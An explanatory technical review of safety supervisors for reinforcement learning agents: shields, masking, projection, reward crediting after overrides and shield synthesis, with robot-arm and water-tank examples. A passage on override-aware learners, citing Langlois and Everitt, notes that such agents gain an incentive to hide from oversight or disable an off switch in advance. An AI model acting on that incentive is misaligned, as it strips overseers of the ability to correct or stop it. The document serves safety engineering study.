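# Safety supervisors for reinforcement learning agents: structure, effects on debugging and interpretability, and engineering cost

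## What is a safety supervisor, and why place one beside a learning agent?

A safety supervisor is a component that sits between a learning agent and the system it controls. It checks each action the agent proposes, lets safe ones through, and blocks or replaces those that could lead to harm. The agent usually uses reinforcement learning, which means it improves by trial and error, and it may control a robot arm, a drone, a car or a chemical process. Supervisors have different names in different engineering communities. A shield is a supervisor computed from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. A safety filter corrects actions on the original system, which is often continuous. Aerospace engineers use the term run-time assurance. The main alternative to a supervisor is end-to-end learning, in which a single learned controller must both do the task and stay safe.

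Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, trained a simulated six-joint arm to reach target positions while a simulated person, animated from motion-capture recordings, came to work at the same table. Without a supervisor, the arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes (an episode is one attempt at the task), or roughly 1,200 times in a training run of 6,000 episodes. In a second experiment, where the person stood across the shortest path to the target, the arm hit them in almost every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of episodes later on.

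A collision penalty, however it is tuned, can't teach the agent to avoid its first collision, because the agent receives the penalty only afterwards. A learned controller also usually needs many such examples before its behaviour changes reliably. These collisions are harmless in a simulator, but each one injures someone if the agent is learning beside a real person. Thumm and Althoff tried a large penalty and saw no improvement, though they left out the detailed results, so this is weak evidence against penalties in general.

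With a supervisor that stopped the arm before the person could come within its reach, the same learning algorithm caused no such collisions in any episode.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the angles and speeds of the arm's joints and the position of the person's hands. It chooses an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a single number called the reward. Thumm and Althoff's agent received −1 for each step until it reached the target, and 0 when it got there. The rule that maps states to actions is the policy, usually written π, and learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward.

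The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write it as a tuple (S, s₀, A, P, R):

- S is the set of states and s₀ the state in which the agent starts.
- A is the set of actions.
- P gives, for each state and action, the probability of every possible next state.
- R gives the reward for each transition.

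"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid. When the drone flies north from a certain cell, it reaches the cell to the north with probability p, and the wind carries it north-east into a building with probability 1 − p.

The agent maximises the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The robot arm used γ = 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward under its current policy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes it as a prediction of long-term usefulness. A low value makes the agent less likely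 to choose actions that lead to that state, but it doesn't rule them out.

To find better behaviour, the agent also has to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know. Thumm and Althoff's agent began with 5,000 random actions of up to a fifth of a second each, or as much as 17 minutes of random motion next to a person. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that even an agent that only exploits what it has learned may still choose an unsafe action.

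### Specification, abstraction and safe set

A supervisor needs a precise statement of what must never happen, called a safety specification. It can be a set of forbidden states or a logical formula. In one example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a 100-litre hot-water tank must never overflow or run dry, and its inlet valve, once opened or closed, must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear. In temporal logic, which has operators for "always" (G) and "at the next step" (X), the first requirement is written G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100). A list of forbidden water levels could not express the valve rule, because whether the valve may close depends on when it opened. Both are safety rules in the strict sense because any violation shows up after finitely many steps. "The drone eventually arrives" is a different sort of requirement, since no finite delay proves that the drone will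 never arrive.

People choose the specification, and they can reasonably choose different ones. Thumm and Althoff required the arm to be at rest before any contact, so they counted a person walking into the stationary arm as safe. Such collisions ended about 10% of episodes in the first experiment. Two years later, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, allowed a moving arm to touch a person if its kinetic energy stayed below the pain and injury thresholds for the body part touched, which let the robot work faster.

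The supervisor also needs an abstraction, a simplified model of what actions lead to that keeps only what matters for safety. For the tank, it records that an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second and that between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. It omits how the heater's energy use varies with the water level, which is unknown and is what the agent has to learn. For the drone, Koenighofer and colleagues omit the temperature and the destination. An abstraction may be coarse, but it has to be cautious, because the guarantee fails if the real tank can do something that the model excludes.

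Even with a specification and a model, a supervisor must do more than check whether the next state is forbidden. Alshiekh and colleagues explain why with the example of a car heading for a cliff. Suppose the car travels at 30 metres per second, its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second each second, and a supervisor checks every tenth of a second whether the next position lies beyond the edge. The car covers 3 metres between checks, so the supervisor raises the alarm only when the edge is at most 3 metres away. The car needs about 56 metres to stop, so it is too late to brake long before any check fails.

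Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the highest safe speed for a vehicle approaching an obstacle as √(2ad), where d is the distance to the obstacle and a is the maximum braking deceleration. Their example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet violated a safety rule but can no longer avoid doing so.

A safe set consists of the states from which some sequence of actions can keep the system out of forbidden states for good. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) defines it through a property called controlled invariance. A set of states Ω qualifies if it contains no forbidden state and some policy can keep the system in Ω from any starting state in Ω. A computer can therefore check safety one step at a time, because if the next state is in Ω, there is still a way to remain safe indefinitely.

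A robot that stays still, clear of every obstacle, is in a safe set, but it does no useful work. Finding a large safe set is harder, and the set's size determines how permissive the supervisor can be, meaning how many of the safe actions it allows. The most permissive supervisor uses the largest safe set and blocks only actions that would take the robot outside it. Hsu and colleagues note that for most robots of practical interest, nobody can compute that supervisor in reasonable time, so real ones also block some harmless actions.

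### The parts of a supervisor

Every supervisor needs a specification, a way to predict consequences, a decision rule, and a replacement action. Hsu and colleagues group much the same elements into a monitor, an intervention scheme, and a fallback policy. Recent work, such as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), still uses their grouping.

The robot arm has all four. Its specification is that the arm stands still before a person can touch it. To predict consequences, the supervisor encloses the person in capsule-shaped volumes that grow with time, assuming that no human joint moves faster than 2 metres per second, a figure from an industrial safety standard. It encloses the arm's planned path in similar capsules. The decision rule runs every 4 milliseconds, while the agent picks a new movement only every 200. The arm may carry out the next slice of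 its movement if no capsules intersect and if a full stop from the end of that slice would also avoid collisions. Otherwise, the replacement action is the stopping manoeuvre that the supervisor verified one step earlier. Because the arm starts at rest and continues only after the supervisor has verified the next stop, it always has a verified stop available.

A supervisor can replace the agent's action with something gentler than an emergency stop. The base filter in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) monitors how much room a vehicle would have left if it started braking now. When that room falls below a threshold, the filter blends the policy's command with a braking command.

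Keeping the supervisor separate from the policy makes its guarantee independent of how good the policy is, so the guarantee covers an untrained policy as well as a trained one. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers need not repeat the safety verification each time someone changes the main controller. Hsu and colleagues show that, in principle, a policy trained with no regard for safety can perform as well as the best safe policy when it runs under the most permissive supervisor. Engineers usually cannot compute that supervisor, so the performance loss in practice has to be measured.

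The guarantee also holds only if its assumptions do. The robot arm's guarantee does not cover a person who lunges at 3 metres per second, or one whose position the sensors misjudge by more than the assumed error. Thumm and Althoff tested their supervisor in simulation, using a single recorded human motion shifted slightly in place and time. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the system out of every state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a camera recognises the object ahead. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), a running filter needs fresh estimates of the state with justified error bounds, corrective actions that the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the filter's computation fails.

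### Learning to be safe without a supervisor

End-to-end methods need no abstraction or separate component, only a signal that something bad has happened. The simplest of them subtracts a penalty from the reward, so the agent trades off safety against speed. If the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 1 point for each step, then, without discounting, a shortcut that saves ten steps is worth taking whenever the chance of a collision is below 10%. Raising the collision penalty lowers this threshold but doesn't remove it, and a very large penalty can teach the agent to do nothing.

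The constrained Markov decision process separates harm from reward by adding a cost function c, which assigns a cost to unsafe events, and a limit d. The agent maximises its expected return while keeping its expected total cost at or below d. Many algorithms for this problem adjust the penalty automatically, raising it while the cost exceeds the limit. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) consider this formulation appropriate for costs such as battery use or wear, where a little more on one day and a little less on another does no damage.

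A cap on expected cost can allow some violations. If each collision costs 1 and the cap is 0.1 per episode, a policy that hits someone in one episode out of ten meets the cap. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) makes the same point about a process that must not overheat, where the constraint limits the average over many episodes but permits individual violations. A ban requires the probability of any violation, at any time, to be zero. In theory, a cap of d = 0 achieves this, because costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero.

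In practice, setting the limit on violations to zero does not reliably prevent them. Wagner and colleagues tested ten existing algorithms with a zero limit and compared them with their own on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. On a task that imposes a speed limit on a hopping robot, several methods finished every episode without a violation. On two harder tasks, in which a robot must reach goals among hazards, the safest method avoided violations in 88% and 89% of episodes, but its average reward was negative, so it was hardly doing the task. The new algorithm earned positive reward and avoided violations in 68% and 66% of episodes. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards at deployment, and they assume that training happens where violations hurt nobody.

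Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that many constrained algorithms ensure safety only once learning has converged. Their own algorithm aims to meet the cost limit in every training episode. It samples several plausible models of the environment based on what the agent has seen so far, and accepts a policy only if it meets the limit in all of them. This is an advance for learning without a supervisor, but the guarantee still concerns expected cost, and the method needs an initial model with a known error bound and at least one policy already known to be safe.

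Vignola and colleagues argue that without prior knowledge no policy can be certified safe, because any first action might be the catastrophic one. A method that must be safe from the first episode therefore needs a source of knowledge about danger other than the agent's own mistakes. Vignola and colleagues build this knowledge into the learning algorithm, while a supervisor keeps it in a separate component that engineers can inspect and test. Some supervisors permit some risk. Koenighofer and colleagues describe shields that allow an action if the risk of harm within a fixed number of steps can still be kept below a threshold, since a drone among erratic aircraft may have no action with zero risk.

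### Where the idea came from

Control engineers paired untrusted controllers with trusted backups for decades before anyone attached a backup to a learning agent. The best-known pattern is the Simplex architecture, which switches between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which the untrusted controller was a human pilot. A student lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a dive. A collision-avoidance system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Computer scientists reached a similar design from formal logic. In 2015, Bloem and colleagues introduced shield synthesis for reactive systems, which are programs or circuits that respond continually to inputs from their surroundings. An algorithm builds a shield from the specification, and the shield corrects the system's outputs as it runs. Alshiekh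 and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a 2017 paper, which was presented at a major AI conference in 2018. The paper described two versions of the shield, one that gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses and one that corrects its choice afterward. Fulton and Platzer published a related method based on a theorem prover in 2018.

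## Where does the supervisor sit, and what does the learner record when it is overruled?

Koenighofer and colleagues use "pre-shielding" to mean limiting the agent's options before it chooses, and "post-shielding" to mean correcting its choice afterwards. The learning algorithm receives different data in each case. When a supervisor replaces an action, the engineer also has to decide whether to credit the reward to the original action or the replacement.

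### Limiting the choice in advance

In pre-shielding, the shield acts first in each time step. It reads the safety-relevant parts of the current state and returns the set of allowed actions. The agent picks one, and the step continues as usual, except that the shield records the choice because the next set of allowed actions may depend on it.

If the agent has a finite list of actions, the allowed set takes the form of a mask, a row of ones and zeros with one entry per action. Suppose a drone's policy would fly north with probability 0.5, east with 0.3 and west with 0.2, and the shield rules out north. The mask sets north to 0, and dividing the other two by their sum gives 0.6 for east and 0.4 for west. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the masked policy as

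π_m(a|s) = φ(s,a) π(a|s) / Σ_b φ(s,b) π(b|s),

where φ is 1 for an action that the supervisor has verified as safe and 0 for any other.

The learning algorithm has to accept such a mask. Two common algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and deep Q-learning (DQN), have versions that do. PPO adjusts the policy's action probabilities directly, while DQN uses a neural network to estimate Q(s,a), the expected return after taking action a in state s. Packages such as *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pass the mask to PPO at every step.

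Q-learning needs the mask both when the agent chooses an action and when it updates its Q-values. The update moves Q(s,a) towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If that maximum includes forbidden actions, an overestimate for one of them inflates the value of s′, and the agent can never correct the error because it can never try the action. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) restricts the maximum to allowed actions for this reason.

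Masking also requires more work from the supervisor, which must classify every action and not just the one the agent proposes. Krasowski and colleagues note that this work grows in proportion to the number of actions. If the supervisor can verify only one or two actions per state, the agent has too little choice to learn anything useful.

Continuous actions, such as motor torques, can't be listed and masked one by one, so Krasowski and colleagues proposed rescaling them to fit the safe range. If a motor accepts commands from −30 to 30 and the safe range is −10 to 10, a command of 15 becomes 5. The method requires the safe range to be a box with the same centre as the full range, and it alters nearly every command, including commands that were already safe.

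### Correcting the choice afterwards

In post-shielding, the agent can propose any action, and the supervisor corrects it if necessary. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces this to two conditions: the executed action is always in the allowed set, and a proposed action already in that set is executed unchanged. The conditions do not specify which safe action to substitute, so a designer can fix one for each state or draw one at random.

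This arrangement requires very little of the learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it works even with a policy that has finished learning, and that the agent needs no information about the shield. But overwriting can slow exploration, because the agent keeps using steps on proposed actions that are never executed.

**Ranked proposals** reduce that waste. The agent submits several actions in order of preference, and the shield executes the first safe one. The shield chooses an action outside the list only if every listed action is unsafe. A Q-learner can produce the ranking just by sorting its Q-values. If it ranks every action, the shield executes the allowed action with the highest Q-value, which is also what a masked Q-learner would pick when it isn't exploring. The agent can also update its estimates for several listed actions after a single step.

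**Projection** suits continuous actions. The supervisor solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find the safe action closest to the proposal:

minimise ½‖ũ − u‖² over all safe ũ,

where u is the proposal. If a vehicle may safely go at up to 5 metres per second and the policy asks for 8, the vehicle goes at 5. The supervisor needs a meaningful distance between actions and a problem it can solve in time. The answer is unique if the safe set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

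**Switching to a backup controller** ignores the agent's proposed action, as the robot arm's stopping manoeuvre did. The supervisor needs only one safe action per state, so its computation doesn't grow with the number of actions. The backup can be a learned policy. *RECREG* (2026) trains one purely for safety and lets the task policy act only where the backup could still keep the risk within a set budget.

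These replacements also change which actions the agent tries. Suppose an untrained policy draws commands evenly between −10 and 10, and only those between −5 and 5 are safe. Projection turns half of all commands into exactly −5 or 5, so the agent explores the edges of the safe range far more than the middle. Random replacement spreads the unsafe half evenly over the safe range. With a fixed backup action, half of the actions the agent executes would be that one action.

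### Who gets the reward after an override?

A small example shows why it matters what the learner records. An agent faces one state with two actions, s (safe) and u (unsafe), and each episode lasts one step. Action s earns a reward of 1. The supervisor always replaces u with s, so every step earns 1 whatever the agent proposes. The agent stores a value for each action and moves it towards the recorded reward. It proposes both actions many times.

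| What the agent records when it proposes u | Learned value of u | Learned value of s |
|---|---|---|
| u, with reward 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u, with reward 1 minus a penalty of 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s only, with reward 1 | unchanged from its initial value | 1 |
| u with the penalty, and s with reward 1 | 0 | 1 |

**Crediting the proposed action** leaves the values of u and s equal, so the agent has no reason to prefer s. That does no harm while the supervisor is running, but the final policy may well propose u, and Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training. *RECREG* describes an earlier method, Recovery RL, that records actions this way and in effect treats the interventions as part of the environment.

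**Adding a penalty** gives the agent a reason to avoid u without ever experiencing the harm. In the example, any penalty above zero is enough, because the agent could have chosen s for itself. A larger penalty may be needed when the backup controller has a manoeuvre that the agent lacks. If that manoeuvre earns a reward of 3 and the agent's own best action earns 1, then with a penalty of 1 the agent still gets 2 by provoking an override, which is more than it can earn by itself. Alshiekh and colleagues add that a penalty does not guarantee a final policy free of unsafe proposals, so their shield stays on even when a penalty is used.

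Penalties can also distort the task. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid while avoiding another moving robot. Of the shielded agents they compared, only the one that ranked three actions per step and received no penalty found the best path. The others, which received a penalty or proposed only one action per step, settled on worse paths.

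**Recording the executed action** gives the agent a true account of what happened. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend it for post-shielding, because otherwise the agent associates a reward with an action that never took place. However, the agent learns nothing about u. If the initial value of u is 0, the agent soon prefers s, but if it is 2, the agent proposes u forever because no record ever updates that value. This can easily happen, since high starting values are a common way to encourage exploration. Recording both actions, as in the last row of the table, avoids the problem but requires an extra update.

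The learner can't always record the executed action. Krasowski and colleagues left this option out for their backup controller because the controller could pick actions that weren't available to some of their agents.

### On-policy and off-policy learners

The right record also depends on the learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm, such as PPO, assumes that its current policy chose the actions in its data. Off-policy algorithms, such as DQN and the continuous-action algorithms TD3 and SAC, can learn from actions that came from another source.

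PPO makes an action more or less likely according to how well it turned out, assuming that the policy chose that action. This assumption is wrong if the record contains a replacement that the policy would almost never have chosen. Krasowski and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone, using random safe actions as replacements. When PPO with continuous commands learned only from executed actions, the trained agent still needed an override on 86% of steps, compared with 10% when it learned from its own proposals with a penalty. For PPO with a discrete list of actions, the rates were 82% and less than 1%. Learning from executed actions did not harm TD3 in this way (7%, compared with 13% with penalties), and SAC needed overrides on 5% of steps with either method.

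An on-policy learner can still ignore future overrides. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) compared how learners that record the executed action treat the action after it. Q-learning updates toward the value of the best next action, as if the agent will be free to take it, so in the long run it learns the policy that would be best if nobody intervened. Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, uses the value of a single next action instead of the maximum. If that action is the one the environment executed, Sarsa's values account for future overrides. If it is a fresh sample from the policy, Sarsa ignores overrides as Q-learning does, even though it is still on-policy. Evolution strategies, which score whole policies by total reward, adapt fully to overrides.

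Whether it is desirable for an agent to adapt to overrides depends on the supervisor. An agent that takes overrides into account can plan around them, for instance by choosing a route on which the supervisor will let it proceed. But it also has an incentive to reach states where the supervisor has less control, and Langlois and Everitt mention hiding from oversight and disabling an off switch in advance. An agent that ignores overrides has no such incentive, but it may keep planning to use an action that the supervisor will never allow. Langlois and Everitt's result for Q-learning does not apply when the supervisor always blocks an action, because Q-learning can find the best unsupervised policy only if it sometimes experiences every action.

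### Learner, shield and environment as one process

Crediting the proposed action may look like an accounting trick, but it has a sound mathematical reading, in which the supervisor belongs to the environment. Proposing u then simply leads wherever its replacement leads. Krasowski and colleagues write the new transition probabilities as

T_φ(s,a,s′) = T(s,a,s′) if a is safe, and Σ_b π_r(b|s) T(s,b,s′) otherwise,

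where T gives the original probabilities and π_r is the rule for drawing a replacement b. The reward changes in the same way. The result is another Markov decision process, provided that the agent can see everything the supervisor's choice depends on.

In the hot-water tank example, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. Suppose the water level is 90 litres, the valve is open, and the agent proposes to close it. If the valve opened one second ago, the shield keeps it open and the level may rise. If it opened five seconds ago, the valve closes and the level can only stay the same or fall. An agent that observes only the water level and the valve's position sees the same action in the same state produce different results. This violates the Markov property, because the next state also depends on when the valve opened.

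Alshiekh and colleagues solve this by letting the learner see the pair (s, q), where q is the shield's internal state. For the valve rule, q includes how long ago the valve last moved. The next pair depends only on the current pair and the agent's proposal, so the environment and shield together form an ordinary Markov decision process, called a product. A mask removes the forbidden actions from the product but changes nothing else. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes therefore converges on the product.

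The learner doesn't always need q. If the rule only forbids certain states, and the current observation reveals which state of the abstraction the system is in, the shield needs no memory and the learner can use s alone. Leaving out q helps because it can take a great many values when the rules or the abstraction are complex.

For post-shielding, the convergence argument also requires a fixed replacement rule. The rule may be random and may depend on s, q and the agent's ranking, but it must not change during training. Supervisors that learn break this condition. *RECREG*'s backup policy improves during training and widens the region in which the task policy may act, and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* keeps revising its shield from new data. In both cases, the product changes while the agent is learning it.

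Even when the conditions hold, the agent converges to the behaviour that is best for the agent and supervisor combined. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) defines the objective as the discounted return of the loop with the shield included. By this measure, a policy that always proposes u is optimal in the one-state example. The guarantees also do not automatically extend to deep learning. Many of the standard convergence results apply to learners that keep a separate table entry for each state and action, and Bista lists assuming that these results transfer to neural networks as one of the field's practical pitfalls.

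### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared these arrangements most directly. They used two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane despite random disturbances. They trained TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO, each with ten random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone. All supervisors used the same safe set.

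No supervised agent violated the specification. Without a supervisor, the drone agents trained with TD3, SAC and continuous PPO had average violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96 when tested after training, although those trained with discrete PPO had no violations. The methods performed similarly on the pendulum, so the comparison relies mainly on the drone results. When the reward was credited to the proposed action, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward and needed the fewest interventions, averaged over the five algorithms.

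The average hides a good deal of variation. These are the mean scores of three of the trained drone agents, where closer to zero is better:

| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

Masking ranked first with TD3 and last with continuous PPO. For the PPO agents, the standard deviations ran from 0.06 to 0.16, about as large as most of the gaps. The choice of replacement mattered as much as the arrangement: using the backup controller instead of a random safe action improved continuous PPO from −0.39 to −0.27 and worsened discrete PPO from −0.13 to −0.34. Masking may be better than it appears here, because the continuous version had to fit the safe actions into a centred box. Krasowski and colleagues cite an earlier study of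 adaptive cruise control in which masking converged slightly faster than projection.

A penalty helped more consistently. For both replacement and projection, it gave the highest average reward and the fewest overrides, even though it was a simple constant. Krasowski and colleagues recommend using a penalty where possible, and suggest learning from executed actions only with off-policy algorithms. They found that replacement with a backup action, combined with a penalty, was easy to build and among the best performers. They advise against projection unless a suitable filter already exists, because small numerical errors sometimes left its optimisation problem without a solution.

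Their advice is based on two balancing tasks with at most six state variables, in which the goal lies well inside the safe set. Avoiding overrides and doing the task well therefore require much the same behaviour, so a penalty does little harm to performance. It could do more harm where the best route runs close to danger, which may be why penalties led to worse paths in Alshiekh and colleagues' grid world.

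*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025), a newer comparison, explains that projection is hard to learn from because of a problem it calls action aliasing. With a safe limit of 5, proposals of 6 and 60 both become 5 and earn the same reward. The learned value is therefore flat above the limit, so an algorithm that improves its policy by following the slope of the value gets no signal to lower its proposals. In an illustration with a simulated drone, 50 policy updates never brought the proposed action into the safe set. An imperfect value estimate can help, since its errors may supply some slope.

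The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, w‖u − ũ‖², where the engineer chooses the weight w. If w is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for the proposal of 6 and 302.5 for the proposal of 60, which gives the agent a clear direction in which to improve. Krasowski and colleagues' constant penalty is less informative because it would be the same for both proposals.

Markgraf and colleagues also tested a design in which projection is the last layer of the policy and the learning signal passes back through it. The agent then learns values only for executed actions, which avoids the flat region. But the signal vanishes at another point, because changing the proposal from 60 to 59 still produces an output of 5. They prove that both designs have the same optimal return, and that for some algorithms with stochastic policies the individual updates are also identical. With deterministic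 policies the designs differ, and in the experiments aliasing did more damage when projection was part of the policy. After the team added a correction based on the distance between proposed and executed actions, that design matched or beat the penalised alternative across a range of tasks. Putting projection in the policy requires more computation and a supervisor that the learning algorithm can differentiate through, whereas leaving it in the environment requires no change to the algorithm.

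## How is a shield computed from a safety rule and a model?

All of these arrangements need a supervisor that can tell safe actions from unsafe ones. For a shield, an algorithm identifies the safe actions in advance from the safety specification and the abstraction. It treats the agent's task as a game against the environment, which the agent loses if it violates the specification, and finds every state from which the agent can avoid losing. The shield then allows only the actions that keep the agent in those states.

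### From a rule to an automaton

Temporal logic makes statements about traces, which are endless sequences of time steps. With the operators G ("always") and X ("at the next step"), Alshiekh and colleagues write one half of the water tank's valve rule as

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

Whenever the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for two more steps. The rule also applies with "open" and "closed" swapped. Each step lasts one second, so the valve keeps each new setting for at least three seconds.

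The valve rule belongs to the safety fragment of temporal logic, which consists of the formulas whose violations all have a bad prefix. A bad prefix is a finite beginning, such as "open, close, open", that breaks the rule however the sequence continues. Adding a deadline can bring a requirement into the fragment. For example, "the drone eventually arrives" is outside the fragment until it is changed to "the drone arrives within 30 minutes".

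A finite machine, called a safety automaton, can therefore read a trace one step at a time and report an error as soon as the prefix turns bad. It has a finite set of states Q, a start state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the next state for each observation and action, and a set F of safe states. A trace satisfies the specification exactly when the automaton never leaves F. Alshiekh and colleagues use a translation from temporal logic to such automata that Kupferman and Vardi published in 2001.

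The tank's automaton is simple enough to build by hand. Its states record whether the valve is open or closed, and whether it has been so for one step, two steps, or three or more. That makes six states, if the valve starts out closed and free to move, plus an error state. The automaton doesn't need to store past water levels, because it goes to the error state as soon as the current level is below 1 litre or above 99.

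### Turning the rule and the model into a game

The automaton detects a violation only when it happens. To determine when a violation becomes unavoidable, the algorithm also needs the abstraction, which Alshiekh and colleagues write as a second automaton. Given the tank's flow rates, the level changes by between 0 and +2 litres a second with the valve open, and by between −1 and 0 with it closed.

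Pairing the states of the two automata gives the states of a two-player game. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks any outcome that the abstraction permits. Because the environment is an opponent, the agent must always prepare for the worst outcome. The agent wins if the play never reaches the error state.

The tank's game has 602 states. One is the error state, and another, the "paradise" state, represents behaviour that the abstraction rules out. The remaining 600 matches the number of combinations of six valve situations and 100 water levels.

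The algorithm solves the game by elimination. Let T(g, a) be the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state g. The algorithm starts with W₀, all states except the error state, and repeats

W_{k+1} = {g in W_k : for some action a, every state in T(g, a) is in W_k}.

Each round removes the states in which every action might lead to a state that is already lost. The number of states is finite, so eventually a round removes nothing and the algorithm stops. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a computer can do this in time proportional to the size of the game graph by working backwards from the error states.

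The remaining states form the winning region W, the largest safe set the abstraction supports. In state g, the shield allows every action a for which all of T(g, a) lies in W.

### The water tank worked through

Counting the level in whole litres from 1 to 99, the elimination takes two rounds:

| Valve | Next setting | Lost after round 1 | Lost after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for 1 step | must stay open | 98, 99 | 96, 97, 98, 99 |
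| Open for 2 steps | must stay open | 98, 99 | 98, 99 |
| Open for 3 or more | free | none | none |
| Closed for 1 step | must stay closed | 1 | 1, 2 |
| Closed for 2 steps | must stay closed | 1 | 1 |
| Closed for 3 or more | free | none | none |

In the first round, if the valve has to stay open at 98 litres, the level may reach 100, so that state is lost. In the second, if the valve has been open for one step and the level is 96 litres, the level may reach 98 with another forced step to come, so that state is lost too. The third round adds no more lost states. Only nine combinations of valve and level are lost, and they determine which actions the shield has to block.

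Suppose the valve is closed and free, the level is 94 litres, and the agent tries to open the valve. After one step the level may be 96, which the table lists as lost. Opening at 93 litres is safe because, in the worst case, the level rises to 95, 97 and then 99 before the agent can close the valve. Opening at level L can add up to 2 litres in each of three steps, so L + 6 must be at most 99, and L at most 93. A supervisor that checked only the next step would allow opening at 97 litres, and would then have no legal way to prevent the overflow.

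The lower limit follows in the same way. Closing the valve can cause an unavoidable loss of up to 3 litres, so L − 3 must be at least 1, and the shield keeps an open valve open until the level reaches 4. Alshiekh and colleagues report the same two limits, 4 and 93, for their shield, although neither number appears in the specification.

### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shield built this way is correct, meaning that the specification holds on every trace that the learner, shield and environment can produce together, and that the shield always leaves at least one action. The agent starts in W, and every state in W has an action whose outcomes all lie in W, so the shield never runs out of actions. Whichever allowed action the learner picks, the next state is also in W. Since W does not contain the error state, the agent never reaches it.

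They also prove minimum interference, meaning that the shield blocks an action only when the abstraction makes this necessary. After a blocked action, the environment can force a violation using only behaviour that the abstraction permits, and because the rule is a safety rule, the violation comes after finitely many steps. So if every outcome that the abstraction permits has positive probability, the blocked action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the learner does later. An environment with such probabilities fits everything observed so far, and nothing in the abstraction rules out that the real environment is like this.

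The real environment may well be milder than the worst case in the abstraction. If the tank's inflow were always 1 litre per second, opening the valve at 96 litres would do no harm, but the shield would still block it. Even a shield with "minimum" interference can therefore block many safe actions when the abstraction is loose. As an extreme case, suppose engineers knew only that the inflow lay between 1 and 33 litres per second. Opening the valve at 1 litre could then add 99 litres and overflow the tank, while never opening it could let the tank run dry. The winning region would be empty, so no shield would exist. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest lowering the safety requirements in such cases. Measuring the inflow more precisely would also help.

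An abstraction that omits some of the environment's possible behaviour is more dangerous. If a faulty valve lets in 2.5 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres can bring the level to 100.5. When the observed behaviour departs from the abstraction, the game moves to the paradise state, where the agent counts as having won, so the shield stops blocking actions. Alshiekh and colleagues define the game this way because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. An engineer who wants protection after a modelling error has to add it separately.

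### Allowing a small risk

The game ignores how likely each outcome is. A one-in-a-billion gust counts as much as a daily breeze, so a shield for a drone in a windy city might block nearly every action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, kept the probabilities in the abstraction and compared each action's risk with a threshold.

The risk of an action is the least achievable probability of a later violation. It is the probability that something goes wrong if the agent takes this action now and acts as safely as possible from then on. For a horizon of h steps, a computer works it out backwards:

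- v_h(s) = 1 if s is an unsafe state, for any h.
- v₀(s) = 0 if s is not unsafe.
- r_h(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) v_{h−1}(s′), summed over all next states s′.
- v_h(s) = the smallest r_h(s, a) over all actions a, if s is not unsafe and h is at least 1.

r_h(s, a) is the risk of action a in state s, and v_h(s) is the risk of the safest action in that state. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

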